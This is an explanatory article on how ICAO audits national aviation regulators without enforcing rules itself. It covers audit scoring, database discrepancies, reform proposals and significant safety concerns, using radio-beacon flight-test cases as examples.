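# Audits without enforcement: how international bodies check national regulators and leave penalties to states

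## How international aviation rules reach an airline

Several international organisations check whether governments regulate an industry properly, but leave it to those governments to license, inspect and punish companies. Civil aviation has the most complete system of this kind. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montreal with 193 member states, adopts safety rules for international flying and audits how well each state makes its aviation industry follow them. It does not license, fine or ground airlines. Bodies that deal with money laundering, shipping and nuclear safety work in similar ways, and some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would copy the idea.

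International aviation rules reach an airline through national law. ICAO adopts standards, which are minimum rules for all its members. Each state writes the standards into its own law and runs a national regulator, which licenses operators, inspects them and penalises them when they break the law. An operator is anyone who carries on a regulated activity, such as an airline, an airport or a company that runs landing beacons. Operators must comply with the national law. Aviation officials call the state's part of this work safety oversight, and it is the only part that ICAO audits. On its website, ICAO calls the interpretation and implementation of its standards a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of state authorities, and it refers questions about a country's rules to that country's regulator.

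### From treaty to standard

The legal basis is the Chicago Convention, a treaty that governments signed on 7 December 1944. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) gives the English text. Under Article 37, each state undertakes to help secure "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation regulations wherever uniformity makes air navigation easier or better. To that end, ICAO adopts standards and recommended practices on subjects that include pilot licences, the airworthiness of aircraft, air traffic control and accident investigation.

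ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, in 19 Annexes to the Convention and six sets of procedures. A new one typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption by the ICAO Council, a governing body of 36 states. A majority of member states can then block an amendment by disapproving it, but according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* this has not happened in over 70 years.

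### Testing a landing beam

An aircraft landing in poor visibility follows radio beams from the ground. In an instrument landing system, one beam marks the centre line of the runway and another marks the angle of descent. The signal drifts as equipment ages, and a new building near the airport can distort a beam without a pilot in cloud noticing. So someone has to fly an aircraft with measuring equipment through the beams periodically to check that the signal is correct.

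Under ICAO's *Excerpt from Annex10, Volume I, Chapter 2*, radio navigation aids that international flights use "shall be the subject of periodic ground and flight tests", but the rule sets no interval. ICAO's guidance in *Excerpts from the manual*, taken from its handbook on testing navigation aids, gives only "suggested" intervals, which states may change to suit local conditions. A state might allow longer gaps for an installation that has needed no transmitter adjustment in four consecutive periodic inspections, provided that it also meets other conditions, such as good agreement between ground and air measurements. If a test is not done on time, the state can extend the deadline after an engineering evaluation, downgrade the landing system to a less demanding category, or take it out of service temporarily.

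International rules on radio beacons do not bind the company that runs a beacon until a state turns them into national law. In Sri Lanka, the head of the Civil Aviation Authority did this by issuing *Implementing Standards on Radio Navigation Aids*, which gives effect to the relevant part of Annex 10 and applies to navigation service providers, aircraft operators and all users of the aids in Colombo's flight information region. Oman has a national regulation, CAR 171, for companies that provide aeronautical telecommunication services. The Civil Aviation Authority of Oman's *Flight Inspection Manual*, issued under that regulation, contains the procedure for flight inspections and the criteria for extending the period between them. The authority prepared a revision for approval in July 2026, and it names both Annex 10 and the ICAO handbook as its technical basis.

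An operator has to show in writing whether it meets the rule. A company that wants a certificate to carry out flight inspections in Oman fills in a checklist from the Civil Aviation Authority of Oman. For each requirement of CAR 171, the company marks whether it complies, partially complies or does not comply, and cites the relevant page and paragraph of its own manual. The first requirement is a named manager with enough authority to ensure that the company can finance everything it undertakes. This financing matters because a company that runs out of money can't continue its inspections.

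ICAO's auditors examine only the state. Under question 7.393 on ICAO's audit list, the state must produce evidence that it has set requirements for flight inspection and that periodic inspections take place. The auditors do not carry out the inspections themselves or certify the company that does.

### Why each state cares how the others regulate

States do not have to follow every standard. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the standard. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has sixty days from adoption to report this, and the Council must then inform all the other states. (ICAO's working timetable is more generous. As ICAO explains, an amendment usually applies from November, eight months after adoption, and states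 can notify differences until a month before that date.)

Departing from a standard can, however, restrict international flights. Under Articles 39 and 40, if an aircraft did not meet an international airworthiness standard when its state certified it, its certificate must list every shortfall, and the aircraft may fly to another country only with that country's permission. The same rules apply to pilots whose licences fall short of international standards.

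Article 33 removes the need for that permission when aircraft and crews meet the standards. Suppose an airline from country A flies every day to country B. Its aircraft have airworthiness certificates from A, and its pilots hold licences from A. Country B must recognise both as valid, without examining the pilots or certifying the aircraft again, if A's requirements meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, an airline with forty foreign destinations could face forty sets of examinations. Article 32 makes one exception. For flights over its own territory, B may refuse to recognise a licence that A granted to one of B's citizens, presumably to stop people from going abroad for an easier test.

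The condition in Article 33 is hard for B to verify. It concerns the requirements under which A issued the certificate, and A's law could match ICAO's standards word for word while A's regulator employed almost nobody to apply it. Article 38 helps little, because B learns of a difference only if A reports one, and a regulator too weak to inspect its airlines is unlikely to keep a careful record of where it falls short. B's passengers and the people under the flight path therefore rely on A's regulator, which B has no right to inspect.

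In ICAO's *Transition to a Comprehensive Systems Approach for Audits* (2004), the ICAO Council wrote that each state has "a vested interest in the safety oversight capabilities" of the others, because pilots trained in one state fly all over the world, and operators and aircraft from one state work in many others. By then, many states were transferring some of their licensing and airworthiness duties to one another under Article 83 *bis*, a later addition to the treaty, and they wanted assurance that the receiving state could carry them out. The Assembly, in which all member states sit, later described the arrangement in ICAO's *A38-5* as a safety system "based on mutual trust and recognition". Article 33 makes recognition a legal duty but does not create trust, which ICAO tries to build mainly through its audits.

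### How the audits began

The encyclopedia entry *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* traces the programme to the 1992 Assembly, where delegates warned that some states seemed unable to carry out their safety oversight functions. ICAO began with a voluntary scheme in which states could ask for an assessment. By October 1998, about 85 states had asked and ICAO had carried out 70 assessments, followed by 30 return visits or reviews. Assad Kotaite, then president of the ICAO Council, gave these figures in an interview with Graham Warwick of *Flight International*. He thought the weak states were poorly informed, short of money or without proper aviation legislation, rather than lacking political will.

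The voluntary scheme left out the hundred of ICAO's 185 members that had not asked to be assessed. In November 1997 a conference of 145 states agreed to make the scheme mandatory, although FlightGlobal reported at the time that critics doubted whether ICAO could enforce it. The Assembly approved the change on 2 October 1998. Its Resolution A32-11 provided for regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonised audits of every member state, and the programme started on 1 January 1999 with a budget of about $5 million for three years.

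The word "mandatory" needs some qualification. When ICAO (1998) announced the programme, it said it would initiate the audits itself but, out of respect for sovereignty, conduct them with the consent of the audited state under a memorandum of understanding. Six years later, the draft resolution that the Council put before the Assembly still only urged states to accept audit missions on ICAO's schedule "as much as practicable". Members have promised to admit the auditors, but ICAO cannot force a state to keep that promise.

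The first audits covered three Annexes, on personnel licensing, the operation of aircraft and airworthiness, because these deal with the activities that cross borders most. ICAO planned to add air traffic services, airports and accident investigation in 2004. While preparing for this, its staff found that they could not usefully audit air traffic services or airports in isolation, because the rules for both depend on other Annexes, including those on charts and telecommunications. The Council also judged that adding Annexes one at a time would be slow and expensive. So in 2005 ICAO extended the programme in one step to the safety provisions of all the safety-related Annexes. Until then, the audits had not covered the rule on flight-testing radio beams, which is in the telecommunications Annex.

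ICAO then carried out about 40 audits a year, in a cycle that ended in December 2010 and required every member state to host at least one. Repeated full audits were a burden on states and on ICAO's budget, and from January 2013, after a two-year transition, ICAO replaced the fixed cycle with continuous monitoring. States now file information on an online platform, and ICAO uses this and other sources to decide where to send auditors and what to check remotely. ICAO counts 36 full audits in the three years from 2022 to 2024, fewer than it used to carry out in a single year. It reports that the programme had nonetheless reached 187 states, or 97 per cent of the membership, by 1 January 2025.

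### Setting, checking, publishing and punishing

Warwick's 1998 article said the new programme gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers, using quotation marks around the word. ICAO could now start an audit without waiting for a request and publish the results after six months, which fell short of actual enforcement. Kotaite wanted to combine pressure on states with technical help. "I do not like sanctions", he said, arguing that boycotting a country would not make its airspace safe.

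People easily run together four different acts here, and much of the argument about international audits depends on keeping them apart.

- Setting a rule. ICAO does this for states, as with the sentence on flight tests in Annex 10. States do it for operators, as Oman did with CAR 171.
- Checking compliance. ICAO checks states. In its own words it "does not directly audit the aviation industry", so whether a particular airline or beacon company complies is for the national regulator to find out.
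- Publishing the result. Anyone can look up aggregated safety results on ICAO's website. ICAO also audits how states protect aviation against attack, and there, as ICAO explains, it shares the results confidentially with other member states and keeps them from the public. An audit can therefore work without publication, or at least ICAO thinks so.
- Imposing a sanction. This means a penalty or restriction, such as a fine, a suspended licence or a refusal to let an airline fly in. States do this.

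ICAO routinely sets rules, checks states and publishes safety results, but it does not routinely impose sanctions. The Convention does contain penalties for states and airlines that lose a formal dispute, including the suspension of a state's vote, according to the articles reproduced in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Publishing an audit result is legally distinct from imposing a penalty, but a country's airlines can lose business over a bad result even if no government acts on it. The states that voted for the audits knew this. FlightGlobal reported in 1998 that they had agreed to use the results only for safety purposes, so that nobody would exploit them for commercial gain.

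A May 2021 case, unrelated to the audits, illustrates how penalties are left to states. Belarus had apparently forced a Ryanair flight to land in Minsk, where passengers including an opposition journalist had to leave the aircraft. ICAO expressed strong concern and called an urgent meeting of its Council. UN News' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* explained that week that ICAO is not a global regulator and could not close Belarusian airspace or impose any other sanction on the country. European Union leaders announced economic sanctions and plans to ban Belarusian airlines from their airspace and airports.

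## Auditing the regulator instead of the airline

In the memorandum of understanding on which the audits rest, each state promises to take part in all audit activities, to keep ICAO informed about its safety oversight and to reply promptly to requests for information. Most of the work this creates is paperwork, and it never quite stops. According to ICAO's *Overview of USOAP CMA* (2023), a set of training slides for national officials, each state must describe its aviation industry on an online platform, compare its rules with ICAO's standards, and grade itself against ICAO's audit questions, with evidence for its answers. (The initials stand for the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme and its continuous monitoring approach.)

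A state cannot raise its score by grading itself generously. Officials use its self-assessment only to plan audits, according to ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025). ICAO does not verify the self-assessment when it arrives, and other states can read it only if the state that wrote it agrees.

### Choosing a state and visiting it

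To decide which states to audit, ICAO profiles each one using indicators such as its last score, the date of its last audit, its traffic, its accident rate and its progress in correcting old problems. A new aviation law, a reorganised regulator, or information from ICAO's regional offices or partners such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can also move a state up the list. ICAO tries to balance the audits across regions, and its budget limits how many it can do. An advisory group asked ICAO to define the indicators, their sources and their relative weights more precisely, so the ranking has presumably involved a good deal of judgement.

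A full audit covers every question that applies to the state. ICAO can also do a focused audit, which covers one subject or only the questions most closely tied to operational risk. If a country is too dangerous to visit or has very little aviation, ICAO can review documents from Montreal, but this review alone does not produce a score.

The auditors work from a standard list of protocol questions. The 2020 edition, which ICAO used for the audits from 2022 to 2024, has 790 questions. Auditors have to assess 525 of them on site and can assess the other 265 from documents. For each question, the list includes examples of evidence a state might produce and the ICAO provisions the question is based on.

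The training slides sum up the auditors' approach as "Show me". If a state cannot produce enough evidence, the auditor marks the answer not satisfactory. Question 7.393, for example, covers the flight-testing of radio beacons. A regulator that made sure every test took place would still fail the question if it kept no records. The burden of proof is on the state, which makes sense because a team on a short visit can't reconstruct years of inspections.

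### Findings and corrections

Each unsatisfactory answer produces one finding. Under the rules in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, a finding can be based on a breach of the Chicago Convention or a failure to implement ICAO's standards. It can also be based on a failure to apply ICAO's guidance or practices generally used in the industry. Some states object strongly to findings based on guidance, because guidance does not bind them.

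After the visit, ICAO sends a draft report, and the state has 45 days to comment. Once the final report arrives, the state has another 45 days to file a plan for correcting the cause of each finding. ICAO then has 60 days to assess the plan, and it sends back any part that does not deal with the problem. The state may start work before ICAO accepts the plan, but it may have to revise that work later. An ICAO regional office then monitors the state's progress.

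Carrying out a plan improves a state's score only after ICAO has checked the result, a step it calls validation. Experts in Montreal can validate a new law or written procedure from documents. For most findings about licensing, inspections and the correction of safety problems, ICAO requires a visit or a video session, because a document can show that a procedure exists without showing that anybody follows it. ICAO normally sends a validation mission once the state has completed about three quarters of its plans in a subject and uploaded the evidence. ICAO (2025) reports 15 such missions and 16 document-based validations in the three years to the end of 2024.

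Between visits, ICAO can issue a mandatory information request if a state has let its files go out of date, if its account contradicts what other organisations report, or if credible evidence points to a serious deficiency. The state normally has a month to reply. If it does not, ICAO marks all the related questions not satisfactory. In the worst cases it can issue a significant safety concern, its formal notice that a state is letting an approval holder operate below minimum requirements, creating an immediate safety risk. This is one of the few points in the process where a state faces consequences for not responding. ICAO issued only four mandatory information requests in those three years and closed all of them satisfactorily.

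### The eight elements and the eight areas

ICAO assigns each audit question to one of eight critical elements and one of eight audit areas. The critical elements are the parts that any working oversight system needs, and the audit areas are subjects such as airworthiness or airports. ICAO groups the first five elements as "establish", which covers what a state needs before it can oversee anyone, and the last three as "implement", which covers the oversight itself.

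| Critical element | What the state must do | Questions (2020 edition) | Global score, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | Pass a law that gives the regulator its powers, including access to aircraft and records | 30 | 78.3% |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | Write detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 109 | 74.9% |
| 3. State system and functions | Set up a regulator with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 72 | 72.6% |
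| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Set qualifications for inspectors and train them | 51 | 63.2% |
| 5. Technical guidance and tools | Give inspectors procedures, equipment and transport, and give the industry guidance | 130 | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Check people and companies before they start | 233 | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Keep inspecting those who already hold an approval | 113 | 63.1% |
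| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Get known problems fixed, by enforcement if necessary | 52 | 57.1% |

| Audit area | Questions (2020 edition) | Global score, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation and regulations | 23 | 78.8% |
| Civil aviation organisation | 13 | 73.8% |
| Personnel licensing and training | 93 | 74.5% |
| Aircraft operations | 126 | 71.9% |
| Airworthiness of aircraft | 186 | 82.5% |
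| Accident and incident investigation | 84 | 56.1% |
| Air navigation services | 122 | 66.4% |
| Aerodromes and ground aids | 143 | 66.4% |

States are better at passing aviation laws than at getting known problems fixed. Licensing counts as implementation, but states score almost as well on it as on legislation. The weakness comes after certification, when the regulator has to keep checking the operator. Around 60 per cent of states, for example, have not developed or implemented a formal programme for supervising airport operators, and 63 per cent have not given their airport regulators enough staff.

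The gap is much wider in some regions. States in western and central Africa average 82.6 per cent on legislation, close to the 84.5 per cent in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region. But they average only 35.7 per cent on the resolution of safety issues, compared with 70.5 per cent in the European and North Atlantic region.

### What a score of 70 per cent can hide

ICAO's headline number is the effective implementation score:

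Effective implementation (%) = (number of satisfactory questions ÷ number of applicable questions) × 100

The calculation excludes questions that don't apply, so a country that builds no aircraft does not lose points for having no oversight of aircraft factories.

Here is an invented example. Two states each have 700 applicable questions, 500 on establishment and 200 on implementation, and each satisfies 490 of them. Both therefore score 70 per cent. The first satisfies 330 of the establishment questions and 160 of the implementation questions, while the second satisfies 430 and 60. On implementation alone, the first state scores 80 per cent and the second 30 per cent. The second has an excellent set of laws and manuals, and a regulator that does less than a third of what the auditors looked for. (The 2020 list divides almost evenly, with 392 establishment questions and 398 on implementation,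 but the same thing can happen with an even split.)

ICAO knows about this problem. It now has a dashboard where member states can see two scores that the headline number doesn't reveal. One covers elements 6 to 8, and the other covers 212 "priority" questions that bear most directly on operational safety. A state with a low priority score is supposed to act urgently.

The formula also gives every question equal weight, whether it concerns training records or the power to ground an airline. It gives no partial credit, so a state that corrects nine of the ten deficiencies in a finding gains no points until it corrects the tenth. States also know in advance what the auditors will ask. ICAO reports that national guidance for inspectors of air navigation services often mirrors the audit questions, when it should tell inspectors what to verify and how. Such guidance may help a regulator pass an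 audit, but it gives inspectors little help when they examine a control tower.

A score can also change because ICAO rewrites the list. When ICAO recalculated everyone's results with the 2020 edition, the global average fell by 1.53 per cent, although no state had done anything differently. ICAO published another edition in 2024, for audits starting after 1 July 2025. It includes a ninth audit area on state safety programmes, through which governments identify and manage aviation risks across the whole country. ICAO planned to test the new method in 2025 and deploy it fully in 2026. Scores from before and after the change will need careful comparison.

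ICAO has published two global averages for 31 December 2024. Its safety report gives 68.67 per cent, and its paper for the 2025 Assembly gives 67.71 per cent. ICAO does not explain the difference, but the two figures probably cover different groups of states. The higher one appears with a ten-year comparison of 159 states that have had at least one audit activity under continuous monitoring. The lower one appears beside a count of all 187 states that ICAO has ever audited. If so, the other 28 states average about 62 per cent, which is plausible for countries that ICAO has not checked for a decade or more. However, both documents give identical scores for individual elements and areas, and these should differ slightly if the groups do. Of the 187 states, 133 score at least 60 per cent and 54 score below that.

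### Scores that changed without an audit

A one-point difference in an average matters little, but Kym Bills found much larger discrepancies in the scores of individual countries. *Surfing ICAO's USOAP CMA online database* (Bills, 2025) describes the discovery, which came during doctoral research at Edith Cowan University in Australia on the methods of accident investigation agencies. In September 2022, Bills printed out several countries' accident-investigation scores from ICAO's public database. Seven months later, some of the scores had changed dramatically.

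The Netherlands' score had fallen from 72.7 to 6.9 per cent, although the database still listed 2008 as the year of its last audit. A drop of that size would mean about 55 changed answers on a list of 84 questions, and ICAO's rules allow an answer to change only after an audit or a validation. The United Kingdom's score had fallen from 83.0 to 69.6 per cent, and the listed year of its last audit had changed from 2018 to 2009. Bills found unexplained changes for eight of the twelve countries in the study. The global average for accident investigation also changed during a single sitting on 17 April 2023, from 53.4 per cent to 54.0 a few minutes later, and then to 54.6.

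Investigators told Bills that ICAO had changed, without announcing it, how it displays results for states with overseas territories, such as the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which may be part of the explanation. That would not account for Finland's loss of seven points or Sweden's of almost sixteen. ICAO replied in November 2023 that the 2020 edition of the questions might have lowered the global average by 1.53 per cent. Bills answered that this could not explain the figures, and it can't explain a fall of 66 points.

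By December 2024, the Dutch score had returned to 68.6 per cent and the British one to 82.4 per cent. The database now dated the British result to 2022, but British investigators had confirmed that that year's audit did not cover accident investigation. Bills had sent ICAO a draft paper on the problem the month before and had received no reply by 1 June 2025. The talk ended with a call for an independent review of the database.

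Bills looked at one audit area out of eight and at twelve countries, so the evidence does not show that the other scores are wrong or that the auditors made mistakes. The trouble may lie in how ICAO stores and displays their results. The public database keeps no history, so Bills could prove the changes only because of the printouts. Anyone who relies on a published score should note the date they read it and be careful about the audit year beside it. When Bills checked in May 2025, the global average for accident investigation was 55.4 per cent.

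### The United States in 2024

ICAO's full audit of the United States in 2024 is a hard test of what its method can detect. In January of that year, a panel with missing bolts blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. In June, Mike Whitaker, then head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told a Senate committee that the agency had been too hands-off with Boeing and had focused too much on auditing paperwork. At the end of the year, ICAO listed nine unresolved significant safety concerns in six countries (Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe), but none in the United States.

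ICAO's auditors could have done their job properly and the FAA's critics could still have been right. A significant safety concern needs evidence that a particular approval holder is operating below minimum requirements and that the risk is immediate. Weak supervision of a manufacturer over several years might never produce such evidence. ICAO's auditors also examine the regulator's system and records, not the assembly line. If a regulator carries out every planned inspection but doesn't notice that workers are leaving out bolts, its records will still look fine.

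The score would not reveal much either. Only 10 of the 186 airworthiness questions in the 2020 edition concern surveillance. If all the questions applied to a state and it failed those ten, its airworthiness score would drop by about five points and its overall score by a little more than one. The list is strongest on laws, procedures and certification, so it is best at finding regulators that lack a basic system of oversight. The FAA has such a system but was criticized for using it badly, which is much harder to capture with yes-or-no questions.

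The audit also came after a long gap. In July 2024 the public database still listed 2007 as the year of the last American audit, according to Bills. Canada went from 2005 to 2023 between audits. ICAO uses its ranking to send auditors where oversight looks weakest. This is a reasonable use of a small budget, but it means ICAO can go nearly two decades without fully auditing a regulator whose certificates the rest of the world relies on.

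### Proposals to audit results

Several governments proposed reforms at the ICAO Assembly of September and October 2025. *A Greater Performance- and Risk-Based Approach to ICAO Audit Programmes*, a New Zealand paper co-sponsored by Australia and Canada, argued that the audits are too prescriptive. In the three countries' view, auditors check whether a state has followed the expected method, even where local conditions call for another, and should pay more attention to whether the state achieves the intended result. The countries also wanted ICAO to concentrate on higher-risk subjects and audit lower-risk ones less often or in less depth.

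In a prescriptive audit, the auditor checks whether the state requires periodic flight tests of the radio beacons and can prove that they take place. An auditor concerned with outcomes might check whether the beams are accurate, and accept any method that keeps them so. This is closer to what passengers care about, but harder to do consistently in 193 countries, because the auditor has to judge whether unfamiliar methods work. Outcomes can also mislead, since a small country with few flights may go for years without an accident even if its regulator is poor. The sponsors accepted that some of the prescriptive baseline must stay, and that some states would prefer to keep the present kind of audit.

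Their complaint about guidance is easier to settle. Recommended practices and guidance are not binding, as standards are, yet an auditor can issue a finding over them that lowers a state's score by the same number of points. New Zealand pointed out that ICAO's separate security audits distinguish more clearly between what is binding and what is not. An earlier expert review had warned, in ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA*, that the audits should not become a way to "require" what is only recommended. This objection seems right, because if ICAO wants a practice to be compulsory, it can propose it as a standard and let the member states object.

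The United States made the same point about guidance and went further into the details. In the United States' *Apporter des améliorations constantes à l'USOAP-CMA de l'OACI*, the French text of its paper, it named four questions that rest only on guidance or recommended practices and said that recent audits had still produced findings of this sort. It objected that the list had grown from 790 questions to 851 in the 2024 edition, after the expert review had asked ICAO to keep the number down. Its other requests included:

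- recognition for partial compliance, and for states that reach the same level of safety by another route
- extra weight in the score for elements 6 to 8, which would help with the problem of the two states at 70 per cent
- more focused audits, of which ICAO did six in 2022 and 2023 and none in 2024
- at least two auditors for each area in countries with large or complex aviation systems, and more consistent interpretation of the questions
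- more time to file corrective plans when an audit produces many findings

It also proposed that ICAO prioritize the highest-risk states for up to two years, starting by January 2027, while finishing the reforms that earlier groups had recommended. A permanent steering committee would oversee the work.

All four countries had recent experience of the system or a stake in its rules. ICAO had carried out full audits of Canada in 2023 and the United States in 2024, and a focused audit of Australia in 2023. New Zealand's paper says that recent results did not prompt the proposal, and the merits of its arguments don't depend on who makes them. Still, ICAO would probably visit countries with well-funded regulators less often under a stricter ranking by risk. The long gap before the American audit is a reason for caution about such a ranking.

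The Assembly's Executive Committee left the choice between the two models open. According to ICAO's *Executive Committee Report* (2025), it supported a new expert group to advise the Council on how the safety audits should develop. It sent the American proposals to that group, and the New Zealand proposals both to that group and to an existing task force on security audits. The committee also noted that ICAO already ranks states by risk, and that minimum standards apply whatever style of oversight a state adopts. In its plans for 2026 to 2028, ICAO says it will study outcome-based assessment of the questions while protecting standardisation.

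South Africa, by contrast, wanted ICAO to judge states only on ICAO's own audits and to stop using results from outside organisations. The committee replied that outside data helps ICAO choose which states to visit and what to cover, but that only evidence from an ICAO activity can change an answer. The resolution that the committee sent to the full Assembly includes a new clause that directs ICAO's Secretary General to analyse why some states score low or fail to keep up their improvements, which seems overdue after 26 years of audits.

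### Consent, auditors and money

None of these reforms would help with a state that keeps postponing its audit. States postponed ten audit activities between 2022 and 2024, and ICAO reported that such requests had increased significantly. The problem is worse for its security audits, with requests to postpone about 30 per cent of them. Many requests arrive too late for ICAO to prepare another country, so the slot is wasted, along with the auditors' travel plans and on-the-job training.

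Six ICAO members have never had a safety audit: Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. Afghanistan and Iraq have had only reviews of their documents. War explains some of these cases and very small aviation sectors probably explain others, so a missing audit does not mean that a state refused one. As a result, ICAO knows least about several of the places where oversight is likely to be weakest.

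ICAO also depends on its members for auditors, because its own staff cannot meet the demand for audits. Thirty-one states lent experts for short periods and eight lent them for longer, while EASA did both. ICAO's roster had 114 auditors at the end of 2024. Only 14 were qualified to examine accident investigation, the area with the lowest scores, and 34 were 60 or older. The arrangement is cheap and brings in people who know the work. But the governments that ICAO audits also supply many of its auditors, and a government that needs its inspectors at home can leave ICAO short.

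Funding for the audits is also uncertain. An earlier Assembly asked the Council to move the whole programme into ICAO's regular budget over time, but ICAO says its audit programmes have instead become more dependent on voluntary contributions. Experienced staff are retiring, and a budget with no nominal growth makes them hard to replace. ICAO has proposed to spend 15 per cent more on audit staff in 2026 to 2028, if it receives the funds. The shortage also affects what the audits can cover. When Kazakhstan suggested adding lawyers to the teams and the United Arab Emirates suggested specialists in dangerous goods, the Executive Committee noted that each extra expert would raise the cost of an audit considerably and increase the programme's deficit. Kazakhstan's suggestion still went to the expert group.

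ICAO uses an escalating procedure to discourage postponements. A state must request a postponement at least 120 days before the scheduled activity and give a compelling reason, such as a natural disaster, war or civil unrest. In the last 90 days before an audit, or 60 days before a validation, ICAO allows no change without such a reason. If a state postpones without one, ICAO invites it to repay what has already been spent on preparations. ICAO also reports the postponement to its Council and lists it, with the reason, in a plan that only member states can read.

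If a state repeatedly postpones an audit without good reason, ICAO may send it a mandatory information request. If the answers are missing or alarming, the state can lose points on its score or receive a significant safety concern. ICAO may also refer it to a review board that deals with states in difficulty. This gives ICAO some leverage over a state that will not let the auditors in, because the state must then prove in writing what they would have checked on site. However, according to the training slides, ICAO will not issue a request or a concern over a postponement alone. The 2025 resolution still only urges members to accept audits on schedule "as much as practicable", the same words that the Council put before the Assembly in 2004.

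## Significant safety concerns and their publication

ICAO's auditors recorded 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985, according to the audit programme's newsletter, *USOAP Insight* (2026). ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records one new significant safety concern raised that year. A state can correct most findings over months or years, under a plan that ICAO has accepted. ICAO raises a significant safety concern when a danger cannot wait that long. It warns all its other members and, if the state does not deal with the danger in time, posts a warning on its public website.

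### The four parts of the definition

ICAO defined a significant safety concern in a February 2010 bulletin. Manjit Singh, deputy director of ICAO's Asia and Pacific office, reproduces the definition in training slides for national officials. It has four conditions, all of which must be met at the same time.

- An approval holder is operating. The airline is flying, the airport is open or the beacon is transmitting.
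- The operation does not meet minimum requirements. These include the state's own rules as well as ICAO's standards.
- The state allows it. If the regulator has already grounded the airline or switched off the beacon, ICAO has nothing left to raise.
- The result is an "immediate safety risk to international civil aviation". Poor training that might cause an accident in ten years' time would not qualify.

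The state's own rules matter here because ICAO's are often loose, for example on how often to flight-test a radio beacon. In one of Singh's training cases, a state had copied the suggested intervals from ICAO's handbook into its own regulation 210, then left beacons in service after their tests were overdue. Because the intervals had become that state's law, ICAO could treat the lapse as a breach. In all seven of Singh's cases, the state was failing to apply a rule it had written itself. This fits the audit scores, which show that states are better at writing rules than at inspecting operators afterwards.

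A state's audit score is separate from whether it has a significant safety concern. At the end of 2024, 54 audited states scored below 60 per cent, but only six states had an open concern. One of the six was Liberia, which scored 27 per cent in its 2022 audit, according to African Pilot's *Liberia, ICAO and BAGASOO Launch Urgent Aviation Safety Reforms* (2025). Another was Russia, which scored about 81 per cent, well above the world average. The score counts how many parts of an oversight system a state can show to the auditors. A state can lack half of them without any immediate danger, or have nearly all of them and still allow a dangerous practice to continue.

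A significant safety concern can be about something other than a country's airlines, so it does not mean that those airlines are unsafe. Of the nine open concerns that Singh counted, eight were about air navigation services, and seven of those involved instrument flight procedures, the published paths that pilots follow through cloud. If nobody has checked a path for obstacles, foreign and local airlines run the same risk when they follow it, so a passenger who switches to a foreign airline because of ICAO's warning may be no safer.

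ICAO says on its public results page that a concern "does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency" in an airline, an airport or an air navigation provider. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires a breach of minimum requirements and an immediate risk. The two are consistent if the risk comes from not knowing whether something is safe. A landing beam that nobody has tested for five years may be accurate, but pilots descend through cloud assuming that somebody has checked it. ICAO advises people who want to know about a particular airline or airport to consult the travel advice of national or regional authorities.

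### Beacons that nobody had tested

One of Singh's cases shows how a missed flight test becomes a significant safety concern. The state's regulation required periodic flight tests of radio beacons. Its guidance called for tests at least every six months for an instrument landing system and at least once a year for two other kinds of beacon, which tell pilots their direction and distance from a point on the ground.

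Nobody had calibrated the beacons at two airports since 2019, so their tests were years overdue under the state's own rules. At an international airport, a new direction beacon had gone into service without a flight test. Air traffic services were also not told promptly which beacons were working. The regulator had left the beacons on, and pilots on international flights were relying on them.

ICAO recommended that the regulator immediately suspend the use of all beacons serving international flights until the regulator was satisfied with their test results. The regulator should then set up regular tests and make sure that air traffic services learn promptly when a beacon fails. ICAO addresses these recommendations to the state and does not switch off beacons or give orders to the companies that run them. If the regulator ignores the advice, ICAO's next step is to tell others.

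A country that suspends beacons can lose flights in bad weather, and ICAO does not always ask for suspension. In a very similar case, where the tests had stopped in February 2020, ICAO told the state to carry out the tests and any necessary maintenance, without asking it to suspend anything in the meantime. Singh does not explain why the two states got different instructions. The reason may be the new beacon that had never been tested, but the difference still supports the United States' request for more consistency in the audits.

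The state with regulation 210 had even less excuse, because its own safety staff had warned repeatedly that test deadlines were expiring, and it had still left every beacon on. ICAO told it to temporarily take the beacons that were overdue for testing out of service.

In the most alarming case, a foreign airline designed instrument approaches to both ends of an airport's runway in 2013, using non-ICAO criteria. A test flight revealed additional obstacles, and the airline strongly advised the regulator to survey the area. The regulator never did, but the approaches stayed in the official publications. Some other published procedures depended on a beacon that was out of service. ICAO told the state to suspend all its instrument approaches until it had proper checks in place.

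### From discovery to public warning

ICAO can raise a concern during an audit, or at any other time on evidence from the state or elsewhere. If an audit team finds the problem, its leader tells the state immediately, and the state can start correcting it before ICAO's headquarters has decided anything.

| Step | Time limit | Who knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| An ICAO committee confirms or dismisses the preliminary concern | 15 days from identification | ICAO and the state |
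| The state replies to ICAO's letter with evidence of what it has done | 15 days | ICAO and the state |
| The committee reviews the reply and, if the danger remains, confirms the concern and notifies all member states | None given | All member states |
| ICAO posts the concern on its public website if the state has not resolved it | 90 days after the notice to states | Everyone |
| ICAO removes the concern once it accepts the state's solution | Immediately | Everyone |

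If everyone uses all the time allowed, other governments learn of the danger after about a month and passengers after about four months. That is slow for a risk ICAO calls immediate. The state has a strong reason to act in the first month, because ICAO never announces a concern that is resolved by then. During the next 90 days, passengers depend on other governments, which have the full technical details and can restrict flights or warn their citizens.

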